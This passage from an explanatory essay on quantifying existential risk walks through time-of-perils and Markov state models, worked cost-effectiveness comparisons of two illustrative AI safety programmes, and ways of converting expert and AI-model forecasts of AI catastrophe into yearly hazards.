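The value is large only in the lower left of the table, where the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the later risk hardly matters, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on improving that chance. The second will almost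 certainly die within the year whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad concludes that pessimism about present risk generally weakens the case for reducing it, but this is too strong if the perilous period is short. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, so for a two-century peril it rises until the risk reaches 50%. If the post-peril risk is 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries when the perilous risk is 20%, but only 2 when it is 2%. Someone who thinks that AI is very dangerous, but that the danger will pass within a century or two, can therefore consistently hold that the danger makes safety work more valuable.

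### From centuries to years

A model that moves in steps of a century is too coarse for programmes whose effects may last five years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in yearly steps. The expected value is the sum over all years of each year's value multiplied by the chance of surviving through the end of that year. The evaluator can then choose any path for the risk over time.

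In one worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which compounds to 20%, and then falls to 0.01% a year. The world ends after 10,000 years at the latest. Under these assumptions, humanity can expect about 5,116.5 more years. A programme that halves the risk for the first five years raises that to 5,145.2, a gain of about 28.6. As a rough check, multiplying the risk removed, about 0.56 percentage points, by an expected future of some 5,100 years gives nearly the same answer.

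In both Thorstad's model and this example, the peril ends on a fixed date if humanity survives until then. A programme can make the perilous years safer but can't change when they end. Many AI safety proposals aim to end the peril, for instance by developing reliable methods of control or establishing a lasting inspection treaty. To represent them, the model must treat the end of the peril as a transition with its own probability.

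### Two programmes in a three-state model

The running example has three states: perilous, secure and permanent loss. Civilisation starts in the perilous state, where each year it has a probability d = 0.002 of permanent loss and a probability s = 0.02 of becoming secure. Once secure, it has a smaller yearly probability e of permanent loss. Permanent loss is absorbing, meaning civilisation cannot leave that state. All the example's inputs are illustrative, so adapting it requires recomputing the results.

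| From | To perilous | To secure | To lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perilous | 0.978 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Secure | 0 | 1 − e | e |
| Lost | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Repeating the yearly step gives the chance of being in each state at any date. With e = 0.0001, the chances are:

| Year | Perilous | Secure | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 95.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 32.9% | 60.8% | 6.3% |
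| 100 | 10.8% | 80.5% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 82.6% | 17.4% |

The hazard in this model falls from 0.2% a year to about 0.03% after a century, because a civilisation that survives that long has probably become secure. In the Durham cohort, the hazard rose over time because more of the survivors were ill.

The evaluator does not have to add up thousands of rows to find how long civilisation can expect to last. Let T_S be the expected number of years from the secure state. A secure civilisation has the current year, plus a chance of 1 − e of being in exactly the same position a year later:

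T_S = 1 + (1 − e)T_S, so T_S = 1/e

The perilous state works the same way, with one more place to go:

T_P = 1 + (1 − d − s)T_P + sT_S, so T_P = (1 + s/e)/(d + s)

With e = 0.0001, civilisation can expect 9,136 years from the perilous state, and with e = 0.001 only 955. (These formulas count a year as soon as it begins, while Thorstad counts a century only if humanity survives it. The difference is always one period. It is trivial in a yearly model, but it would turn Thorstad's four centuries at 20% risk into five.)

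The claims about the testing and treaty programmes were about absolute risk and don't show which transition would change, so the example needs two new programmes, each costing $1 billion. Programme A makes the perilous years safer, as better testing of AI systems might, by cutting d by 1%, from 0.002 to 0.00198. Programme B makes the peril more likely to end, as a lasting solution to the control of AI might, by raising s by 1.5%, from 0.02 to 0.0203. Both effects last as long as the peril does, and every year of survival counts equally.

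| | Without either | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever becoming secure | 90.91% | +8.3 basis points | +12.2 basis points |
| Expected years in peril | 45.5 | +0.04 | −0.61 |
| Expected years in total, e = 0.0001 | 9,136 | +8.3 | +11.6 |
| Expected years in total, e = 0.001 | 955 | +0.87 | +0.61 |
| Expected years within the first 100, e = 0.0001 | 94.4 | +0.05 | +0.035 |

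The choice of which programme to fund depends on the hazard in the secure state, even though neither programme affects that state. With the lower post-peril hazard, B costs $86 million per expected year of civilisation and A costs $120 million. With the higher hazard, A costs about $1.15 billion per expected year and B about $1.64 billion.

The reason is in the first two rows. B raises the chance of reaching the secure state by more than the other programme does, and reaching it adds 1/e years on average. But B also shortens the perilous period by 0.61 years. Those years are lost, because a secure civilisation lasts 1/e years on average no matter when it becomes secure. B's net gain is 0.00122/e − 0.61 years. The 0.61-year loss is negligible next to the 12.2-year gain when e is 0.0001, but it cancels half of the gain when e is 0.001. The ranking of the two programmes reverses at some value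 of e in between.

Another reason A does better over the first century is that its benefit arrives sooner. A lowers the chance of loss from the first year. B has no effect until some of the possible civilisations have become secure earlier than they otherwise would have, and its effect then grows a little each year. By year 100, each programme has raised the chance of survival by about 7.5 basis points, and from then on B is ahead. A funder who counts only the next century should choose A at either value of e, but one who counts the whole future has to form a view about e.

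### When three states are too few

A new state is worth adding if it differs from the existing states in value or in which states can follow it, and if one of the programmes might affect it. Otherwise, it only adds more numbers to guess.

The clearest candidate for an additional state is a collapse from which humanity might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and lasting decline in the capacities that sustain modern global society, and distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A collapse that permanently prevents recovery counts as a loss, but the three-state model has no state for a recoverable one.

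As an illustration, suppose a perilous civilisation also has a 0.3% yearly chance of collapse. Once collapsed, it has a 1% yearly chance of returning to the perilous state and a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent loss. With e = 0.0001, a collapse reduces the expected future from 9,037 years to 8,306. The essay *fruit picking as an existential risk* proposes measuring such setbacks in "units of extinction", the share of the expected future that they destroy. This collapse amounts to 0.08 units. Cutting its probability by 1% would be worth about an eighth as much as programme A's 1% cut in the probability of direct loss.

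That result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If a collapsed civilisation has a 1% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of being lost each year, a collapse loses 0.49 units, and cutting its probability is worth about three-quarters as much as A's cut. The essay argues that longtermists should treat non-extinction catastrophes almost as urgently as extinction. A commenter replied that this conclusion depends on the numbers, since expressing a collapse as a fraction of an extinction does not make that fraction large. The commenter is right, and the two versions of the example differ only in a probability that nobody has measured.

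Arepo (2023), in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, describes a calculator for questions of this kind. It has seven states:

- extinction
- preindustrial, after a collapse that undoes the industrial revolution
- industrial, with no weapons yet that could cause another collapse
- current perils, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945
- future perils, for a civilisation that has fallen back and then regained dangerous technology
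- multiplanetary, with at least two isolated settlements that could each survive alone
- interstellar, which also includes security reached by any other route

Because of the extra detail, the user has to supply up to 26 transition probabilities, compared with three in the running example. Six are for moves from current perils to each of the other states. Civilisation can never return to current perils, so the four other states it can leave have up to five exits each, which adds up to 20 more.

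Permanent bad outcomes that leave humans alive need their own absorbing state if a programme affects them differently from extinction. A model with a single "lost" state gives them the same weight as extinction. Suppose half of d is the chance of permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never again control their future. If that condition lasts as long as the secure state and a year of it is worth 30% of a secure year, preventing it is worth about two-thirds as much as preventing extinction. If life in it is worse than not existing, preventing it is worth more than preventing extinction.

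The secure state can be too broad as well. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against dividing futures into those that avoid existential catastrophe and those that do not, because the ones that avoid it may differ greatly in value. A programme meant to improve the values or institutions of a surviving civilisation would score zero in the running example. To count its benefit, the evaluator would need at least two secure states with different yearly values.

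The world might also enter a second perilous era after a safer interval. Muñoz Morán compares this case with a single perilous era and finds that the second era lowers the value of a five-year risk reduction now by about 18%, a modest correction compared with the effect of e. An evaluator could reasonably leave the second era out of a first model, although returning peril would matter more if there were a third or fourth era.

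Separate absorbing states for different causes are useful when programmes target different dangers. Ismam's *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov* builds a model with eleven such states from Ord's estimates for the next century. In that model, nuclear war has a 0.095% chance of being the catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. Eliminating nuclear war lowers the total risk by only 0.082 percentage points, because some of the futures saved are then lost to AI or engineered pandemics. Crediting a programme that eliminated it with the full 0.095 points would overstate the benefit by about 15%.

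### The assumption that only the current state matters

All these models are Markov models, which means that the chance of each next step depends only on the present state, a property statisticians call memorylessness. In the running example, a civilisation in peril has a 2% chance of becoming secure next year whether it entered the peril yesterday or 200 years ago, regardless of what it has learned or built since.

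Ismam notes that assuming a constant hazard is a known weakness of the medical version, where patients who have been ill longer are more likely to die, but expects the effect on existential risks to be small. Some historical evidence supports the assumption. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* finds that past civilisations were about as likely to end when old as when young. But those were regional societies without modern technology, and others survived them, so the pattern is weak evidence about a global civilisation with AI.

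Recovery from collapse is a stronger counterexample. A civilisation that rebuilds may find the easily mined fuel and metals gone, which is the main concern of *fruit picking as an existential risk*, but it may also have ruins to learn from. Arepo separates current from future perils for these reasons, and a user can give the two states different transition probabilities. If the yearly chance of becoming secure were 1% after a collapse instead of 2%, the chance of ever becoming secure would fall from 91% to 83%, even with no further collapses.

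Splitting a state in this way is the usual remedy for a Markov model's lack of memory. A commenter on Ismam's post suggests separate states for an ongoing great-power war or pandemic, either of which might change several other risks. Fixed delays can require many states. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which simulates a thousand years of growth and collapse, keeps a collapsed civilisation dormant for a fixed number of years before it recovers. To reproduce a hundred-year delay, a yearly Markov model would need a hundred successive states, which health economists call tunnel states. A single state with a 1% chance of exit each year gives the same average delay, but it makes one year the most likely length of a collapse.

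Another kind of memory is what the evaluator learns about the hazard from survival. A second commenter on Ismam's post points out that Ord's estimates already include uncertainty about the true rate, so compounding them as if the rate were known overstates the long-run risk. Suppose the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.04% or 0.36%, which averages to 0.2%, the same as d. Leaving aside any move to security, the chance of surviving a century is 83% if the evaluator calculates each case separately and averages the results, and 82% at a constant 0.2%. Over a thousand years, the figures are 35% and 14%. Most civilisations that last that long had the lower hazard, and a model with a single d can't account for this. The evaluator should run the whole model once for each possible d and then average the results.

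### Faults in the transition table

Two states overlap if civilisation can be in both at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* gives the example of a recoverable collapse that happens while humanity is permanently disempowered. An evaluator who lists both as states and estimates their probabilities separately will count such futures twice. The evaluator can avoid this by adding a combined state or setting a rule for which label takes priority. Vague definitions also lead to wrong estimates. Arepo's definition of extinction changed from the end of sentient human descendants to the end of all sentient life, and Arepo corrected this after a reader noticed. The second event is less likely, so a probability estimated under one definition would have been wrong under the other.

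Each row of the table must sum to one, because civilisation must be in one of the states next year. It is easy to break this rule when entering a programme's effect. Programme A lowers the perilous state's chance of loss by 0.00002, so the chance of staying in that state must rise by the same amount. If the evaluator forgets this, the row sums to 0.99998 and the model shows no benefit from A, because the missing probability disappears each year just as if civilisation had been lost. The same mistake with programme B makes the row sum to 1.0003 and raises B's benefit from 11.6 years to 136. A spreadsheet should check the row totals for every programme as well as for the baseline. In continuous-time models such as Ismam's, the entries are rates and each row sums to zero, so copying figures from one kind of table into the other also produces meaningless results.

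Mixing period lengths is harder to spot. The running example uses a yearly risk of 0.0001, which compounds to about 1% a century and matches the top row of Thorstad's table. The bottom row also has a risk of 0.0001, but per century (0.01%), so the risk is about a hundred times lower.

The most serious mistakes assign a programme to the wrong transition. If the evaluator entered B as a 1.5% cut in d, its benefit would rise only from 11.6 to 12.5 years at e = 0.0001, but from 0.61 to 1.30 years at e = 0.001, where B would wrongly rank above A. If the evaluator applied A's 1% cut to e as well as d, as though testing today's systems also protected the secure state forever, A's benefit would rise from 8.3 years to about 100.

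Some programmes affect two transitions. Slowing AI development might cut the yearly danger by 10%, but it might also delay whatever would make civilisation secure. If the evaluator enters only the first effect, the modelled gain is 84 extra years at e = 0.0001. If s also falls by 10%, the chance of ever becoming secure does not change, and the gain shrinks to five extra years in peril.

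## Choosing the baseline transition probabilities

The running example used invented numbers for the yearly chance of loss in the perilous state (0.2%), the yearly chance of becoming secure (2%), and the post-peril hazard (0.01% or 0.1%). An evaluator looking for better numbers will mostly find cumulative forecasts, such as "20% this century" or "5% by 2100". These often combine several causes and differ over what counts as a catastrophe. The arithmetic for converting them to yearly probabilities is easy, but the judgements involved can change which programme appears most cost-effective.

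### From a century to a year

Suppose the risk over T years is R and the hazard is constant. The rate and the yearly probability are

rate = −ln(1 − R)/T

yearly probability = 1 − e^(−rate) = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T)

A 20% risk over a century is equivalent to a constant risk of 0.223% a year. Dividing 20% by 100 gives 0.2%, which is close enough here, but this shortcut is inaccurate for large risks. The period T also has to be the time remaining when the forecast is made. For a forecast made in late 2026, "20% by 2100" covers 74 years, so the annual risk is 0.30%.

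Many quoted totals for existential risk cover several causes. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human causes and 1 in 50 from other human causes, with much smaller figures for nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters. These add up to 19.0%, which is too high because civilisation can be lost only once. Ismam multiplies the chances of surviving each cause and gets a total risk of 17.8%. That is close to Ord's total of 1 in 6, which the Australian Treasury (2026) quotes in a ministerial speech.

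Rates, unlike probabilities, can be added, so the hazard should be divided among causes using rates. Ord's figures imply a rate of 0.105% a year for AI and 0.197% for all causes together, so AI accounts for 54% of the total. If both rates are constant, the chance that AI ends civilisation within a century is 9.6% instead of 10%, because another cause sometimes comes first. The running example's 0.2% is almost the same as Ord's total. If an evaluator takes it to cover all causes, a programme that cuts the rate for AI by 1% cuts the perilous hazard by only 0.54%.

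An estimate of total risk over a century also doesn't show how that risk is distributed over time. Ismam assumes for illustration that the AI hazard grows. The post's table gives a doubling time of five years, but the coefficient beside it reproduces Ord's 10% only if the hazard doubles every ten years (at five, catastrophe would be practically certain). With ten-year doubling, the yearly hazard rises from 0.0007% to 0.7% over the century, and the risk in the first decade is about 0.01%. With a constant hazard, the risk in that decade is 1.05%. A programme that cut AI risk by a tenth for the next ten years would therefore remove about a hundred times as much risk if the hazard is constant as it would if the hazard doubles every ten years, although both assumptions give the same 10% risk over the century.

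### Ongoing risks and one-time risks

Anders Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* distinguishes state risks, which last as long as a condition lasts, from transition risks, which come from passing through a change. Asteroids are a state risk. The first development of superintelligent AI might be a transition risk, if a civilisation that got through it no longer faced the same danger. On a survival curve with a logarithmic vertical axis, a constant state risk appears as a straight downward line and a transition risk as a vertical drop.

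The timing of the drop does not affect the chance of survival in the far future if its size and the later hazard stay the same. But reducing an ongoing risk helps more the sooner it happens. Sandberg concludes that humanity should want a risky transition early if it lowers the ongoing risk and rushing does not make it more dangerous. If the transition does not lower the ongoing risk, humanity may do best to postpone it indefinitely.

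Suppose, for illustration, that the ongoing hazard is 0.2% a year and that a transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe would lower it to 0.01%. Going through the transition in year 10 gives an 84% chance of surviving 500 years. Waiting until year 100 lowers that chance to 71%, or to 79% if the delay makes the transition perfectly safe. A 20-year delay, from year 10 to year 30, leaves the chance at 84% if it reduces the transition risk from 10% to 6.5%. Someone who expects two more decades of safety research to reduce the risk further than that should favour the delay.

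An evaluator who confuses a one-time risk with a recurring one makes a large error over long horizons. A civilisation with a 10% chance of dying in a single transition has a 90% chance of surviving it. If the evaluator instead models the 10% as the risk in every century, the civilisation has only a 35% chance of surviving a thousand years.

The three-state model can represent a transition risk without an extra state. Suppose advanced AI has a 2.2% chance of arriving in any year, and its arrival has a one-in-eleven chance of being fatal and otherwise makes civilisation secure. The yearly chance of loss is then 0.2% and the yearly chance of security is 2%, as in the running example. Forecasters can estimate separately when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to be fatal.

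### What past survival can and cannot show

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would be one in ten. They therefore treat one in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit and one in 87,000 as a likely one. They also test whether the estimates are biased because only a species that has survived can look back at its record, and find that plausible forms of this bias change the limits little.

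The bound is most useful for setting the hazard in the secure state. The running example's lower post-peril hazard, one in 10,000 a year, is about nine times the likely limit on natural extinction, so most of it must represent human-made dangers. But the record covers only extinction. It provides little evidence about whether an earthquake, an eruption or a plague could bring down a modern industrial society, because no such society existed for nearly all of the period it covers. It also provides no evidence about AI.

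Survival carries some information about new hazards too, through a different route. Suppose the risk per century is constant but unknown, and the evaluator begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Let r be the risk. The chance of surviving n − 1 centuries is (1 − r)^(n−1), so after that many centuries the expected risk in century n is

∫ r(1 − r)^(n−1) dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)^(n−1) dr = 1/(n + 1)

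with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The risk is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second and 1/11 in the tenth. Nothing has become safer in the meantime. As in the earlier example of two possible hazards, long survival is a sign that the hazard was low all along.

After 2,000 centuries, the rule puts the risk of natural extinction at about one in 200,000 a year, well within the bound. For AI, the count has to restart at n = 1 because earlier centuries did not contain the danger. The evaluator can also use a less pessimistic prior, such as one that starts at Ord's 1 in 6 and falls by the same logic, as 1/(n + 5), to 1/15 in the tenth century. The chance of surviving all ten centuries is then 33%, compared with 16% if the risk stayed at 1 in 6.

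Under the uniform prior, the chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1), which shrinks so slowly that the expected number of future centuries is infinite. Humanity can expect to survive about 4.2 of the next 100 centuries and 8.8 of the next 10,000. With a constant 50% risk per century, it could expect to survive one century in total. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prior's weight on hazards close to zero, so anyone who averages over hazards should explain how they chose that weight.

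### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Since no record exists for AI, the inputs have to come from opinion, which varies in quality. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) finds that existential risk researchers still cite poorly executed estimates when better ones exist. It recommends wider use of structured methods, in which experts see one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

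The best-known older exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and included both experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%.

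A later project, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 participants in two groups to find out why people disagree about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%, and neither moved far towards the other. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100 because they cover a broader outcome, but they suggest that part of the disagreement is about timing. A low estimate for 2100 is therefore weak evidence that someone expects a low hazard afterwards.

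The most useful current source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked for the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts' median forecasts, without a scenario, were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Assuming slow AI progress to 2030, the medians for the same dates were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Assuming rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, they were 1%, 5% and 10%.

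The institute has since asked AI models the same kind of question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. In September 2026, the median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with the four forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. One reason to take these figures seriously is that an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, and the models have presumably read many of the human estimates, so their forecasts are not independent.

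Cumulative forecasts for several dates convert to annual probabilities better than a single figure for the century, because the evaluator can calculate a separate hazard for each interval. For example, the experts' estimate of the chance that catastrophe has been avoided falls from 98% in 2050 to 95% in 2100, which implies a hazard of 0.06% a year.

| Source | To end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
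|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Four AI models | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

These hazards are approximate because the median answers for different dates may come from different people. Even so, the experts' hazard is nearly flat without a scenario, while the models' hazard more than doubles after 2030 and later falls by half, a difference the totals don't show.

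For the panel's first report, respondents forecast what share of panellists would later say that a scenario best matched reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which is different from a 23% chance that the scenario comes true. These answers therefore don't give the probabilities needed to weight the scenarios by likelihood. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first presented the 23% as a plain probability, then corrected its wording after a reader objected.

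### Matching the outcome

Estimates of the probability of "catastrophe" may define the word differently. In a June 2026 study from MIT, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. LEAP's experts gave 0.3% for the same date, but the two results hardly conflict, because the MIT study counted a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Definitions also vary when AI insiders casually quote their "p(doom)". Some mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

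Survey estimates may also be conditional. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, with 2,778 respondents, is often cited for its median estimate of a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. That estimate assumes human-level AI will exist at some point and has no deadline. It therefore belongs in the model as the probability that the transition goes wrong, and it can't be converted to an annual probability because the question didn't specify a time period.

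LEAP's question excludes futures in which AI permanently disempowers people without killing them, and includes disasters from which the survivors recover. No widely used survey provides the right correction for both. The 2022 tournament provides a rough correction for recovery. Its median chance of extinction was 30% of the median chance of catastrophe among experts, and 11% among superforecasters. Applying these ratios to LEAP's estimate of 5% by 2100 gives extinction risks of 1.5% and 0.56%.

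One more adjustment remains before these figures can enter the table as d, the yearly chance of loss in the perilous state. Only civilisations still in peril face d, and with a 2% yearly chance of becoming secure, most have left that state by 2100. The hazard in peril must therefore exceed the average hazard. A 5% total by 2100 averages 0.07% a year but requires a d of about 0.13%. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged and e = 0.0001, the gains from programmes A (1% off d) and B (1.5% more chance of security each year) are:

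| Reading of LEAP's 5% | d | Years gained, A | Years gained, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every such catastrophe is existential | 0.13% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 30% are, as experts' medians suggest | 0.04% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 11% are, as superforecasters' medians suggest | 0.014% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The ranking reverses when d is around 0.03%. Two evaluators who accept the same forecast of AI catastrophe could still fund different programmes if they disagree about how many survivors would rebuild.

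*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does a similar calibration for engineered pandemics. It converts forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into a yearly "peril rate", and the remaining extinction risk (0.9% by 2100 for superforecasters) into part of the chance that the present era ends for some other reason. It also illustrates a useful check on whether forecasts are consistent. Someone who gives a 5% chance of a pandemic by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from one implies that any such pandemic would cause extinction. Few forecasters would accept that, so the figures need rechecking before they go into a model.

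### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI give a rough starting point for s, the chance of becoming secure. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert probability of 80%. If it happens, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

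Multiplying through gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The implied yearly chance is about 1.6% until 2039, then 2.6% or 2.7% until 2065, and 2.0% after that. A constant 2.2% approximates this fairly well and happens to equal the running example's total chance of leaving the perilous state.

These dates may well be too late. The same panel forecast that by the end of 2026 AI could do software tasks that take a person three to four hours, with 80% reliability. One system reached three hours and six minutes in May, while the survey was still open. If the danger lies in the transition, earlier dates would raise d and s together and leave the chance of eventual security unchanged.

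The larger uncertainty is how often arrival would lead to security, which no panel has asked about. If half of the non-fatal arrivals brought lasting protection and the other half left civilisation as exposed as before, s would be 1%, whatever the forecasts of AI progress.

### The case against using such probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted 2026), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor identify three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but extinction from AI has no comparable cases. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes, since neither is evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable theory, as physicists can for asteroid impacts,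 but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at predicting events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers make guesses seem more authoritative than they are.

Waiting for evidence may not narrow the range of plausible baseline probabilities much. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that two people can start with very different probabilities and see years of data that fit both views about equally well. Ten years without a catastrophe would shift the odds between a yearly risk of 0.1% and one of 0.01% by less than 1%. Common sense doesn't set limits either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out very small and very large numbers, whereas the probability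 of extinction from a given cause has no natural floor. A wrong guess could be off by many orders of magnitude.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right, but it applies less to a funder than to a government. They are writing about public policy, where officials must justify coercion to people who disagree, and they allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. A funder choosing between A and B also can't avoid the question by leaving d blank. With the other inputs fixed, choosing B to maximise expected years is reasonable only if d is above roughly 0.03%, and stating a value for d lets others challenge it. This is a reason to state a probability, but it doesn't show that the probability is reliable. An evaluator who can't defend a single figure may still be able to defend a range, and some decision rules accept ranges as inputs.

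Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes fun of the headline number but sees some use in forecasting smaller, observable harms. LEAP's panel has begun to do this. Its median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. The answers to these questions would show which forecasters understand AI accidents, but extrapolating from 50 deaths to extinction would still require judgement.

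### Will the hazard fall?

Thorstad's formula for the perilous period showed that the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on the hazard after that period. Few of the forecasts above extend past 2100, and none gives a hazard for after the perilous period, so that number has to come from an argument about why the hazard would change.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, first written by Leopold Aschenbrenner and later revised with Philip Trammell, models a society that can spend on consumption or on safety. Growth creates new dangers, but as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and staying alive is worth more to them, so they shift resources into safety. The risk of catastrophe therefore rises for a time and then falls. Faster growth brings the dangerous stage forward but also shortens it. Even in this model, catastrophe is inevitable if production raises the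 risk much faster than safety spending can reduce it, and the later version notes that poor policy can reverse the benefit of faster growth.

Thorstad doubts that this mechanism applies to the worst dangers. Consumption causes climate change, but a laboratory can develop a pathogen or an AI system without the rest of the economy consuming more, so those risks may not fall as people grow richer and turn away from consumption. Thorstad is also sceptical of the hope that humanity will become wiser, because its supporters have not shown how wisdom would cut the hazard by the orders of magnitude they need. In the growth models, risk falls because society spends well on safety, so Shulman and Thornley's finding that governments underspend on catastrophe prevention supports these doubts.

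A commenter on Thorstad's paper replied that constant risk is the strange assumption, because 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. Sandberg's curves show that if a growing population makes the hazard fall exponentially, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. For example, that chance is 75% if the hazard starts at 0.2% a year and halves every century. But a larger population protects much better against disasters that strike one place at a time than against an adversary that can follow people wherever they settle, or a failure in software they all use.

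The number of people able to cause a disaster may grow too. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which each actor with access to a lethal technology has a small yearly chance of using it. If a constant number of actors gives an even chance of destruction within 600 years, increasing that number by 1% a year shortens the period to about 190 years. Wealth and technical progress usually spread access, so the economic growth that pays for safety in Aschenbrenner's model could raise the hazard in this one.

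The strongest reason to expect a large fall in annual risk is that safe AI might reduce other risks as well as its own. Solving the problem of controlling AI would remove the largest single risk on Ord's list, but his estimates for the other causes would still total 0.091% a year. That gives an expected future of about 1,100 years and is close to the running example's higher post-peril hazard. To reach the lower one, safe AI would also have to suppress engineered pandemics, war and whatever dangers come next, perhaps by detecting threats early or enforcing agreements that governments cannot enforce now. It would have to keep doing so for thousands of years without anyone turning it to other ends. An evaluator who uses e = 0.0001 is assuming something like this whole scenario, and should assign it a probability and use a higher e for the remainder.

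### Sepulveda-Jimenez's comparison of three structures

Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) tests how far the choice of hazard shape determines the answer. The question, which Sepulveda-Jimenez calls deliberately ill-posed, is how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. The comparison uses three structures, with rates per century:

- a time-of-perils model, in which a dangerous period gives way to a safer one
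- a continuous-time Markov chain, in which civilisation passes through phases while several causes of collapse compete to end it
- a causal model, in which the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop, so that the danger at any date is a result of the model instead of an input

Sepulveda-Jimenez starts with a joint prior, a probability distribution over all the rates. A shared factor links their logarithms, so that if one rate is higher than expected, the others tend to be higher too. Only the natural background rate is based on observation, through Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's bound. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updates the prior on the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100, using partial pooling, which treats each group of forecasters as informative but lets the groups differ, so that no single group determines the result. Further runs leave out each group in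 turn and vary the strength of the prior.

The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranges from about 0.01 in the "post-alignment" case to about 0.49 in the causal model's "observational" case. If the hazards were constant, these medians would correspond to 0.001% and 0.067% a year. The gap between model structures exceeds the uncertainty within any of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for long-run existential risk mostly reflects the modeller's choice of structure.

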